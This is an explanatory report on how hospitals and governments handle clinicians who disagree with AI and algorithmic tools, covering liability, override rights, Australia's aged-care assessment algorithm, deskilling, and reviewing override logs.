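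Developers have an interest in leaving clinicians with the final decision and the liability that comes with it. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But some companies have started to accept part of the liability. Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance for its prescription renewals in Utah. Anderson says the state is considering shared liability, and he thinks more companies may accept some liability as their products become more autonomous.

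Patients' lawyers need to find a defendant against whom they can prove a case. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from a provider of malpractice insurance for nurses and other health professionals, lists factors that affect a patient's chance of redress. They include how severe the harm is, how easily the patient can prove negligence and causation, how responsibility is divided among the developer, clinicians, hospital and patient, and whether federal law blocks the claim. (In the US, FDA approval under its strictest review can prevent some state-law claims against a device maker.) Another factor is how attractive the case is to lawyers, who may turn down a claim that would cost more to prove than it could recover.

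Protecting doctors from liability makes it harder for injured patients to get compensation unless they have another remedy in place of the malpractice claim. A malpractice case usually needs expert evidence about one clinician's decision, while a case against a developer may need experts to examine the model, its training data and several software versions, much of which the developer controls. A family with a strong claim for a small sum might not find a lawyer willing to take it.

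### What a policy can change

Hospitals can't change the law of negligence, but they can change their contracts, their insurance and the information they keep. Legislators can do more. These are the main options:

| Measure | Effect on defensive testing | Effect on patients' redress |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for reasoned decisions | Could reduce it if it covers both following and overriding | Removes a defendant unless another party becomes liable |
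| Disclosure of error rates | Could reduce it for tools with many false alarms; may increase it for very accurate tools | Helps patients show that a tool was unsuitable |
| Limits on contract terms | Small, since the clinician may still be sued | Can stop a vendor from avoiding claims through its licence |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | Small, and an insurer's conditions could increase it | Makes it more likely that a developer can pay |
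| No-fault compensation | Probably large | Pays patients who can't prove fault, but the amounts may be lower |

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. The best version would cover clinicians whether they follow or override an approved tool, provided that they rechecked the case when required and gave a specific reason at the time. It should not cover a clinician who dismisses an alert without reading it, or one who accepts an output that the patient's other results plainly contradict. It should also apply only if the patient can claim from the hospital or developer instead. Otherwise, a seriously injured patient could be left without compensation because everyone involved had acted reasonably.

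Under employment law, a hospital is normally liable when a doctor it employs makes a negligent mistake. But as Berz points out, an AI system is not an employee. If the doctor acted reasonably and the tool's output was wrong, the hospital isn't automatically liable for the error as it would be for an employee's negligence.

Disclosing error rates is relatively easy and has some experimental support, but the figure has to match the kind of disagreement in the case. For a dismissed alert, that means the share of false alarms among alerts that contradicted a normal reading, in the software version used that day. Disclosure won't always help hospital staff. If a tool is right in 90% of disagreements, that figure will count against a doctor who overrode it, but this doesn't justify withholding it from the patient. Berz adds that if doctors know a tool performs worse for the patient's group, they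 may have to explain that risk before relying on the tool.

NSO advises healthcare buyers to take advantage of a buyer's market by bargaining for an indemnity, adequate insurance for the developer, help with monitoring, and a promise that disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. The insurance matters as much as the indemnity, because an indemnity from a start-up that has run out of money is worth little. A hospital that can't negotiate these terms can still decline to use the tool for high-risk decisions. A legislature could help more by making some disclaimers unenforceable against injured patients, though developers would probably respond by raising prices or withdrawing some products.

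Professional bodies can also clarify what counts as reasonable use of AI. HealthExec, a trade publication, summarises advice that physicians should press their professional organisations to evaluate algorithms in their own fields. According to that advice, these organisations are well placed to write guidelines on judging AI recommendations for individual patients. A doctor who could show that they followed such a guideline would have a much better defence than one who relied on their own opinion of the tool.

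Berz suggests no-fault compensation in limited areas where it's impractical to work out who was responsible. Patients would be paid for certain injuries without proving that anyone was negligent, so doctors would have less reason to order tests to protect themselves. One disadvantage is the cost. Another is that the scheme would weaken the financial incentive to prevent mistakes, unless it charged more to developers and hospitals with poor records. It would also need legislation. It's probably most useful for AI agents that act without a clinician's approval, because there may be no individual decision for a court to examine.

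A hospital's policy can also create legal risk. If the policy requires a second opinion and a doctor doesn't get one, the patient's lawyer can easily argue that the doctor fell below the hospital's own standard. Hospitals should therefore require only what staff can do on an ordinary night shift. They should also avoid requiring staff to investigate every alert, because that would make defensive testing official policy.

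### Model clause

A hospital could adopt the following wording once its lawyers and insurer have reviewed it. A state or country that wants to protect clinicians from lawsuits would need a separate statute.

> We judge a clinician's decision by whether it was reasonable on the information available at the time. Agreeing or disagreeing with an AI tool does not prove that care was good or poor. We will defend and insure our clinicians against claims arising from a reasoned, good-faith decision to follow or override a tool. Clinicians should not order a test only to protect themselves from blame. If we require staff to use a tool and they use it as we instructed, we accept responsibility to the patient for harm caused by its errors. We will not knowingly sign a contract that makes us or our clinicians pay for a developer's defective product, or that stops us from disclosing a tool's errors to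 patients, regulators or courts. Developers of tools for high-risk decisions must carry adequate liability insurance and agree to cover losses their products cause. For each version of a tool, we will keep the best available figures on how often its output is wrong, including when it disagrees with our clinicians. We will give these figures to staff, and to patients who bring a complaint or claim. Nothing in this policy releases a developer from liability or limits a patient's right to compensation.

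## Keeping clinicians able and free to disagree

A hospital's promise to defend staff who override an AI tool does little to help a nurse who needs a doctor's permission to override it, or a doctor who has no time to check its output. Some systems allow no override at all. Clinicians who have relied on a tool for years may also lose the skill to notice its mistakes.

### Nurses and trainees who need someone else's approval

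Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that nurse Adam Hart was helping in a Nevada emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were working poorly, and he warned that the extra fluid could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

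The woman could well have had sepsis, as the alert indicated, but Hart objected to the fluids, which the hospital's protocol attached to the alert. A policy that lets staff override "the AI's output" might not cover his objection, so it should also let them override any action that a protocol triggers. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and doesn't supersede it. That position did little to help Hart, who got his way because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

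Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was confident it was a false alarm, because leukaemia can itself raise the white blood cell count. She could depart from the protocol with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required. Nobody would blame her for an unnecessary blood test, so she had good reason to follow the alert even though she was nearly sure it was false.

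Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. In it, 24% said a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these nurses, 17% said they could override the decision, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and the survey can't show how often the nurses were right.

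Seniority does sometimes go with better judgement. In the eardrum test, junior residents who rejected the tool's answer were right much less often than their seniors. But they saw only a photograph, while a nurse may have spent hours with the patient. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that when a doctor and a nurse disagree about what is happening on the ward, he believes the nurse. A junior clinician's objection shouldn't win automatically, but it should quickly reach someone who can act on it. An escalation route needs:

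- A power to pause. The nurse or trainee may hold the disputed action while other urgent care continues. Hart could have held the fluids while a colleague prepared another treatment for the woman's blood pressure.
- A named role with authority to decide, such as the senior emergency doctor on duty. Staff should be able to call that person directly, without going through whoever gave the order.
- A deadline that suits the patient. Five minutes might be right for dangerously low blood pressure and an hour for a routine blood test. If nobody answers in time, the call goes to a second named person.
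- A default for each urgent protocol in case neither person answers, with exceptions written in advance for patients such as those on dialysis.
- A reply to the person who objected, so that they learn whether they were right.

Nurses shouldn't need this route for every alert. Under the graded scheme, they could dismiss low-harm alerts on their own if the hospital's protocols allow it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says decisions remain with its care teams, but a nurse who must evaluate every alert can't choose to stay with a patient who needs them more.

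### An Australian system that assessors cannot override

In August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, asked in a headline why clinicians couldn't override inaccurate algorithm decisions (Modern Action, *Why can't clinicians override inaccurate algorithm decisions?*, 2026). The report was almost certainly about the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which determines how much government-funded home care an older person can get. The ABC programme Four Corners had investigated the IAT days earlier (Australian Greens, *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool*, 2026).

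The health department says the IAT uses a rules-based algorithm, not AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong has the same problem either way, so a policy on disagreement should cover both AI and rules-based algorithms.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains how the system works. An assessor records the person's health and circumstances, using clinically validated tests where needed. The algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing home support based on what the person can do, how well their current help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. A separate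 algorithm sets the person's priority.

In May 2025, official guidance still let assessors adjust the algorithm's results, according to HelloCare (2025). On 31 October, the day before a new aged care law took effect, the department released a manual that limited overrides to residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, assessors had to accept the algorithm's result, even if they believed that a person placed at level 3 needed level 4. The department's reason was that the rules under the new law prescribe the criteria for each level and do not let assessors assign a different level.

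The software kept its override function, which prompts users for a reason. But the department planned to monitor its use and raise overrides outside the guidance with assessment organisations through "contract management", though it promised a supportive approach at first. A reject button like the one the EU's AI Act calls for is useless if the law forbids staff to use it.

Accounts differ on how this happened. ICT&health's *Australia's aged care algorithm tests human oversight* reports that officials discovered shortly before the launch that the law gave assessors no discretion. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If both are true, the department had already decided to remove the override when it told assessors they had it.

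The main objection to the IAT is that it gives some people too little care. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that some people received a lower level of support than they already had. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among several settings that "are all too often accelerating decline".

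Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that 989 requests for review were made after the IAT became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of those two groups combined. Most of the other requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. The IAT's overall error rate is probably much lower than 59%, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review. But an assessor with the power to override the tool might have corrected some of these mistakes the same day.

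The department's best argument is consistency. Funding is limited, and if every assessor could raise a person's level, people with the same needs might get different amounts depending on who assessed them. Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that the minister, Sam Rae, also told Parliament that the algorithm relies on what assessors record. Both points are fair, but consistency doesn't help someone whose problem the algorithm measures badly. In June the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the IAT had repeatedly failed to capture how urgent their cases were.

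The testing also gave limited support for removing human discretion. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data from 22,002 trial assessments for the department. It thought it prudent to run a funding classification for a period before using it to set anyone's funding, and did not examine whether the system could work without a human decision-maker.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that the officials who approve assessments could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.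 In its reply, the department "noted" this proposal and referred to an escalation route for complex cases, which is narrower than what the Ombudsman wanted. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and has announced an independent review of the algorithms.

The Australian Greens, who co-sponsored a bill to restore the override, report in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the Senate had already passed it on 2 July. The bill has since stalled. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that in November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation, but cautions that an override would not repair the algorithm itself.

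For now, assessors can reopen an assessment and change their answers, but the algorithm still sets the level. This works when the assessor made a mistake, but one who believes the answers are accurate and the result is wrong has no honest way to change it. Some may be tempted to adjust their answers until the level rises, which would corrupt the data the department needs to improve the algorithm.

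It would be better to let an assessor substitute a different level of support with a written reason, and then audit the substitutions to see whether similar people are getting similar support. Hospitals can apply the same rule to any system that allocates beds, appointments or services by letting someone change the decision as well as the data. A patient's right to appeal is a poor replacement because, in Australia for example, a frail person or their supporter has to write to the department within 28 days.

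### Pressure to go along with the tool

Clinicians who are allowed to override a tool may still hesitate if their manager counts how often they do it. The override rate alone is a bad measure of performance because it depends on how often the alerts are right. If 10% of a tool's alerts are correct on a cancer ward and 60% in the emergency department, a nurse with perfect judgement would override 90% on the ward and 40% in the emergency department. If the hospital limited overrides to 50%, the ward nurse would fail her appraisal despite making correct decisions, and a colleague who accepted every alert without reading it would pass.

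Hospitals should keep individual clinicians' override rates out of appraisals, bonuses and contract targets. An unusual rate can justify reviewing some of the clinician's cases, and a very low rate deserves as much attention as a very high one.

Productivity targets can have a similar effect even if they don't mention overrides. Hospitals often buy AI to save time and may then fill that time with more patients. But Scientific American reports that studies of software that writes up consultations found savings from negligible to 22 minutes a day. If a hospital had added patients expecting to save an hour, its doctors would be short of time and could easily skip checking the software's output. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent that phones patients before a heart procedure saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. A nurse there testified that nurses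 still had to check its work, so the real saving may be smaller.

Managers can estimate how long reviews will take before they set a target. If a pharmacist gets 40 AI recommendations in a shift and needs two minutes to review each properly, the reviews will take 80 minutes. If the pharmacist has only 20 minutes, the hospital should reduce the number of recommendations or add staff. Otherwise it shouldn't count the pharmacist's approval as a safeguard.

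Few laws address reprisals for overriding a tool, but broader protections can help. New York's Labor Law bars employers from retaliating against health workers who refuse to take part in a practice that they reasonably and in good faith believe is improper patient care. Hart's refusal seems to fit that description, though he worked in Nevada. In Texas, nurses can ask for "safe harbor", a peer review of an instruction they believe would breach their duty to the patient, and the law protects them from retaliation for asking. These laws fit a dramatic refusal better than the ordinary case of a nurse who dismisses several alerts a day and later gets a poor appraisal.

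A more specific California bill, AB 858, would have let staff who provide direct patient care override health technology when their professional judgement and the patient's interests required it, and would have prohibited retaliation. It did not become law. Assessors in Australia currently have no power to override. The Australian bill would give them that power, which matters more to them than protection from reprisals for using it.

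Union contracts can give staff a say before a hospital adopts a tool. UC Davis Health planned to introduce BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a contract provision to request a formal discussion with management first. Nurses asked how well the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to alerts. She says they got few clear answers. The hospital went ahead, then dropped the sensor after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. A stronger contract could require management to answer such questions in writing before launch, and could bar it from disciplining staff who override a tool in good faith.

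Employers also have a reasonable case for reviewing overrides. A clinician who dismisses a correct alert can harm a patient, and in the eardrum test clinicians wrongly rejected far more answers than they wrongly accepted. If a nurse gives no reason for an override, the hospital can't tell whether the nurse noticed something the tool had missed or simply didn't look. A complete exemption from review would protect careless overrides as much as justified ones.

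The best compromise is to review how the clinician made the decision as well as how it turned out. Reviewers should look at what the clinician knew at the time, whether they did any recheck the policy required, and whether their reason made sense. They should also examine a sample of cases in which clinicians followed the tool, or staff will learn that agreeing avoids scrutiny. Honest mistakes should lead to support or training. Discipline should be for conduct such as repeatedly dismissing serious alerts unread or falsifying a record. The manager responsible for the tool's success should not be the one who decides on it.

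### Whether clinicians lose the skill to disagree

Protection from reprisals does little to help clinicians who can no longer recognise a wrong output. The best-known evidence that clinicians could lose this ability comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

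| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

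Other explanations are possible, because the researchers didn't assign patients or doctors to the two periods at random. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more hurried. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompt and paid less attention without it. If so, their performance might recover quickly.

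Clinicians need some unaided skill to catch the tool's errors and to keep the department working when the software fails. Some loss of that skill might be acceptable if the tool were always available and nearly always right, since patients care more about whether an adenoma is found than about who finds it. Trainees are the bigger worry, because someone who has always worked with the tool may never develop the skill.

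In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Training with wrong AI advice, regular unaided practice and better information about each tool's failures are all plausible safeguards, but they address different problems.

Training that includes wrong advice should teach staff to check what the tool recommends. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with students who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though they were still at risk of following a wrong recommendation. General AI training didn't stop planted errors from misleading the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Hospitals should therefore use practice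 cases with realistic mistakes and repeat them after major software updates. The cases should also include plenty of correct advice, because a course in which the tool is usually wrong would teach staff to reject it.

Regular unaided practice addresses loss of skill more directly, but it could deprive patients of a useful tool. With scans, clinicians can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, so the patient still benefits from the tool. This isn't possible with software that marks polyps during the examination, so doctors could practise on recorded examinations with known results. Recordings also make it easier to measure skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in a single doctor, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided examinations from before the fall and another 820 from after it. It could detect a problem with far fewer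 recordings if it chose them to include many hard-to-see polyps. How often staff need to practise is still a guess, so a department might start with a session every three months and adjust the frequency according to the results.

Telling clinicians about known failures is the cheapest of these measures and probably the easiest to get right. Later evaluations found that a widely adopted sepsis model from the software company Epic was substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic points to studies in which the model improved outcomes, and says its second version performs better. Nurses need to know which version they have and which patients it works poorly for. A sepsis alert could carry a line such as "less reliable in leukaemia; check for kidney failure before giving fluids", which would have helped both Beebe and Hart. The line has to appear with the alert because nurses won't search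 a manual while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

### Model clause

A policy could adopt this wording:

> Any member of staff who believes that following an AI tool, or a protocol it triggers, could harm a patient may pause that action and call the senior clinician named for that area. Other urgent care continues. The named clinician answers within the time set for that kind of case, and a second named person takes over if the first does not. We will not use a system that determines a patient's care, whether or not its supplier calls it AI, unless an authorised person can change both its decision and the information entered into it. We will not punish anyone for disagreeing with a tool in good faith, even if they prove to be wrong. We will not set targets for individual override rates or use those rates to judge performance, and we will set workloads that allow enough time to check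 AI outputs. We may review any decision to follow or override a tool, and staff must explain their reasons when asked. Reviewers will judge the decision on what the person knew at the time. Disciplinary action is only for serious misconduct, such as repeatedly ignoring high-risk alerts without looking at them or falsifying a record. Before staff use a tool for high-risk decisions, we will train them with examples of its correct and incorrect outputs, and we will display its known weaknesses alongside its results. Staff who regularly use such a tool will also practise without it, at intervals set for each specialty.

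## Using records of disagreement to keep the tool safe

Clinicians often override medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. A hospital that found a rate of 96% would know something was wrong, but it couldn't tell from the rate alone whether to retrain its staff or fix its software.

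### Two readings of a high override rate

Frequent overrides may mean that clinicians are ignoring good advice. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 warnings that a drug or dose might not suit the patient's kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Reviewers checked the records behind 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. Forty prescribers triggered almost half of the warnings and overrode 90.5% of their own, so retraining a small group might have fixed much of the problem.

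The other reading is that the alerts are bad and clinicians are right to dismiss them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 medication alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The study deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

A hospital can have both poor alerts and clinicians who override useful ones, because the first problem contributes to the second. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms make overriding automatic, until clinicians also dismiss the alerts that could prevent harm. Telling staff to take alerts more seriously won't achieve much while most alerts are irrelevant.

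The override rate doesn't show which of these readings is correct. Somebody has to check whether the overrides were justified, which is why *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence on appropriateness as well as rates.

### Treating overrides as training data

In April 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed using overrides to improve the system. They treat each override as a labelled preference, showing that the clinician preferred a different action to the one the AI recommended for that patient. Chatbot developers use similar comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, training the model towards the answers people prefer. Overrides could be more informative, because an expert makes the choice and the hospital can later see what happened to the patient.

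Their main example is an AI recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. Clinicians might override it for five kinds of reason, and each calls for a different response:

| Type of override | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has said they don't take their medicines, but this isn't in the record | The information the tool receives |
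| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The recommendation |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing in the tool |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The tool's information about local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient instead | The support the clinician gets |

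The method works as follows:

1. The system records whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected the recommendation, what they did instead and how the patient fared. A modification is especially useful because it shows how the recommendation should change.
2. Software estimates the probability that each override belongs to each type. If most skilled colleagues accept a recommendation that one clinician keeps rejecting, for example, lack of confidence is a likely explanation.
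3. A model learns which action is better for which patient, giving more weight to clinicians with a higher estimated capability in that field.
4. A second model re-estimates each clinician's capability from how well the first model predicts their choices. The two steps then repeat.
5. Developers compare the result with patient outcomes that they kept out of the training. If the actions it favours go with worse outcomes, they reject it and start again.

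Singh and colleagues suggest updating the capability estimates weekly and the recommendations monthly, with a full re-estimation every quarter.

In the third step, the probability that a clinician prefers their own action to the recommendation is σ(β × (value of own action − value of recommendation)), where σ converts any number into a probability. The weight β equals β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's capability on a scale from 0 to 1.

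Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the heart failure recommendation because they don't feel able to start the drug, while 15 skilled clinicians accept it. The recommendation is correct, but a simple count is 35 to 15 against it, and a system trained on that count would stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". Now suppose κ is 0.2 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, with β₀ at 0.1 and β₁ at 1. Each of the 35 then has a weight of 0.3 and each of the 15 a weight of 1.0, so the recommendation wins by 15 to 10.5. But if β₀ is 0.5, it loses by 24.5 to 21. The same overrides can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on the value someone chooses for β₀.

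The main risk is that the tool learns clinicians' errors and habits. If the most highly rated clinicians share a mistaken habit, the weighting amplifies it. The fourth step may make this worse, because a clinician whose choices the model predicts badly gets a lower capability score. A clinician who is right when most colleagues are wrong could therefore have very little influence. The check against outcomes should catch some of these mistakes, but only if the hospital records the outcomes and compares them fairly.

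Singh and colleagues acknowledge two further dangers. If clinicians offer minority patients less treatment without a medical reason, the tool may learn to recommend less treatment for them, and the method doesn't yet include a safeguard against this. And once a tool stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so no new data would show that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues advise auditing what the tool has stopped recommending as well as what it still recommends.

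The proposal grew out of work on a single platform, and its authors have not yet reported whether its predictions hold. Hospitals can already use the five types to sort overrides for human review, but they shouldn't let overrides change a tool automatically. A developer should first test any retrained version on separate cases. In the US, retraining an authorised device may also require FDA review, unless the agency has already approved a plan for such changes. The proposal includes a dashboard that shows supervisors each clinician's estimated capability, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise to keep override rates out of appraisals.

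### What to log and who should review it

A record of a disagreement covers only one case, so to judge the tool, the hospital also needs a log of every output, including those that nobody disputed or opened. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that logs the inputs, output, time, model version and clinician's response for every result. Radiologists can rate any output, and a negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason. The platform also tracks performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and how staff took the scan.

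A form like this makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, so a busy radiologist may click "agree" to avoid the questions. The hospital could reduce this problem by also asking for a reason after a small random share of agreements.

The people reviewing the log need clinical knowledge and the power to act. For radiology, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests a group of senior radiologists, the leads for each type of scan, clinical safety and quality staff, and system designers, with authority to restrict or suspend the tool. Nurses or other frontline users should join them when the tool affects their work. Designers can explain an error, but they shouldn't decide whether their own product made one. The group should read individual cases as well as summary charts, since a few dangerous mistakes can be hard to see in the totals.

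*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, a resolution introduced by Matthew Gold and submitted to the American Medical Association (AMA) in April 2026, recommends regular physician-led meetings, for example weekly, fortnightly or monthly. Attendees would review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last meeting, along with proposed treatment and any delayed consequences of earlier care. The resolution is a proposal referred to a committee, so a hospital should check the AMA's policy database before citing it as adopted policy.

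Regular meetings are a good idea, but they should review a planned sample of cases, because a busy tool handles too many to discuss them all. Software that reads 10,000 scans a year produces about 190 cases a week, which would take more than six hours to discuss at two minutes each. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that reviewing every message leads to fatigue and errors, while occasional unplanned reviews are likely to miss important failures.

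For a high-risk tool, a reasonable schedule would be automatic counts every week, a meeting every month and a review of a sample of agreements every quarter. The group should also meet after a software update, and should review serious errors without waiting for any of these dates. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) similarly cautions against relying only on later audits or users' complaints, and combines live clinician feedback with technical monitoring.

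### What a review of disagreements misses

Suppose a tool and its clinicians assess 10,000 cases, each with two possible answers. They disagree on 500 and agree on the other 9,500. The hospital reviews all 500 disagreements and a random sample of 100 agreements, and finds that 3 of the 100 agreed answers were wrong.

| | Cases | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrode the tool | 200 | 60 |
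| Clinician gave up their own answer for the tool's | 300 | 30 |
| Clinician and tool agreed from the start | 9,500 | About 285 (estimated) |

The estimate of 285 false confirmations is 3% of 9,500. Because the sample was small, the 95% range is wide, from roughly 60 to 810. The estimate is more than three times the 90 errors among the disagreements, and a hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss all of the false confirmations.

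Reviewing only overrides would be even worse. It would find 60 of about 375 errors and make the tool look less accurate than it is. The tool was right in 60 of the 200 cases where clinicians overrode it (30%) and in 270 of the 300 where they accepted its answer, so it was right in 66% of all disagreements. A committee that saw only the overrides might withdraw a tool that was helping patients.

A larger sample narrows the range. For notes written by AI, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians could feasibly check 1 in 20, writing their own brief version before they look at the AI's. Checking 1 in 20 of the 9,500 agreements here would mean 475 cases. If 14 of those were wrong, the estimate for all 9,500 would be about 280 wrong, with a range of roughly 150 to 470. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 would be only limited reassurance, since up to about 340 of the 9,500 could still be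 wrong.

The hospital can sample more heavily where a shared mistake would do the most harm, such as scans that both the radiologist and the software called normal. It then has to adjust for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of shared mistakes.

Published figures can also miss errors that clinicians and the tool share. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compared fracture software with radiologists who could consult it. The two differed in 144 of 1,143 cases. The software found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the software missed. The study's figures include no other missed fractures, so it counted none that both missed. There may have been none, but a study that treated agreement as proof that both were right would get the same result.

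### Finding out who was right

A later test sometimes settles a disagreement. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports a review of cases in which software flagged rib fractures that the radiology report didn't mention. The researchers checked 11 of these cases against a CT scan from the same visit. Patients who get a CT scan are often more seriously hurt than those who don't, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the software's other flags were right as often as those checked by CT.

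*Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* describes a simple routine at an Italian orthopaedic hospital that others could copy. An orthopaedist reads X-rays at night, and a radiologist reviews them the next morning. If they disagree, they complete a discrepancy form together and enter the patient in a register. The orthopaedist learns about the mistake within hours, while they can still remember the patient. The routine compares two doctors, but the form could easily include a line for the AI's answer.

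When no test can show whether the clinician or the tool was right, the hospital needs an expert reviewer. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, software and radiology reports differed on at least one detail in 546 of 650 scans. A chest radiologist reviewed these and agreed with the original report in all but two. In the fracture study, by contrast, the software was right in 76 of the 144 disagreements. A hospital should consider restricting the first tool, but it has good reason to make staff look again before they reject the second tool's answer. Reviewers should not know which answer came from the tool, because they may tend to side with a colleague.

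Treatment decisions are much harder to judge. Suppose clinicians follow a tool's advice for 800 patients and override it for 200. Of those whose clinicians followed the advice, 12.5% return to hospital, compared with 20% of the others. Overriding looks harmful until the hospital separates frail patients from the rest:

| | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients who returned to hospital | 30 of 100 (30%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |
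| Other patients who returned to hospital | 70 of 700 (10%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| All patients who returned to hospital | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Patients did slightly better after an override in both groups. The overall figure is worse only because clinicians overrode the tool more often for frail patients, who were more likely to return regardless of what clinicians did.

Statisticians can adjust for differences like this, for example by comparing patients who were equally likely to have their clinician override the tool. But they can adjust only for what is in the record, and clinicians often override a tool because of something that was not recorded. Singh and colleagues add that patients may get later care elsewhere, and that records capture deaths and hospital admissions better than a slow decline. For treatment tools, reviewers should therefore give more weight to whether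 the clinician's reason was sound than to how one patient did.

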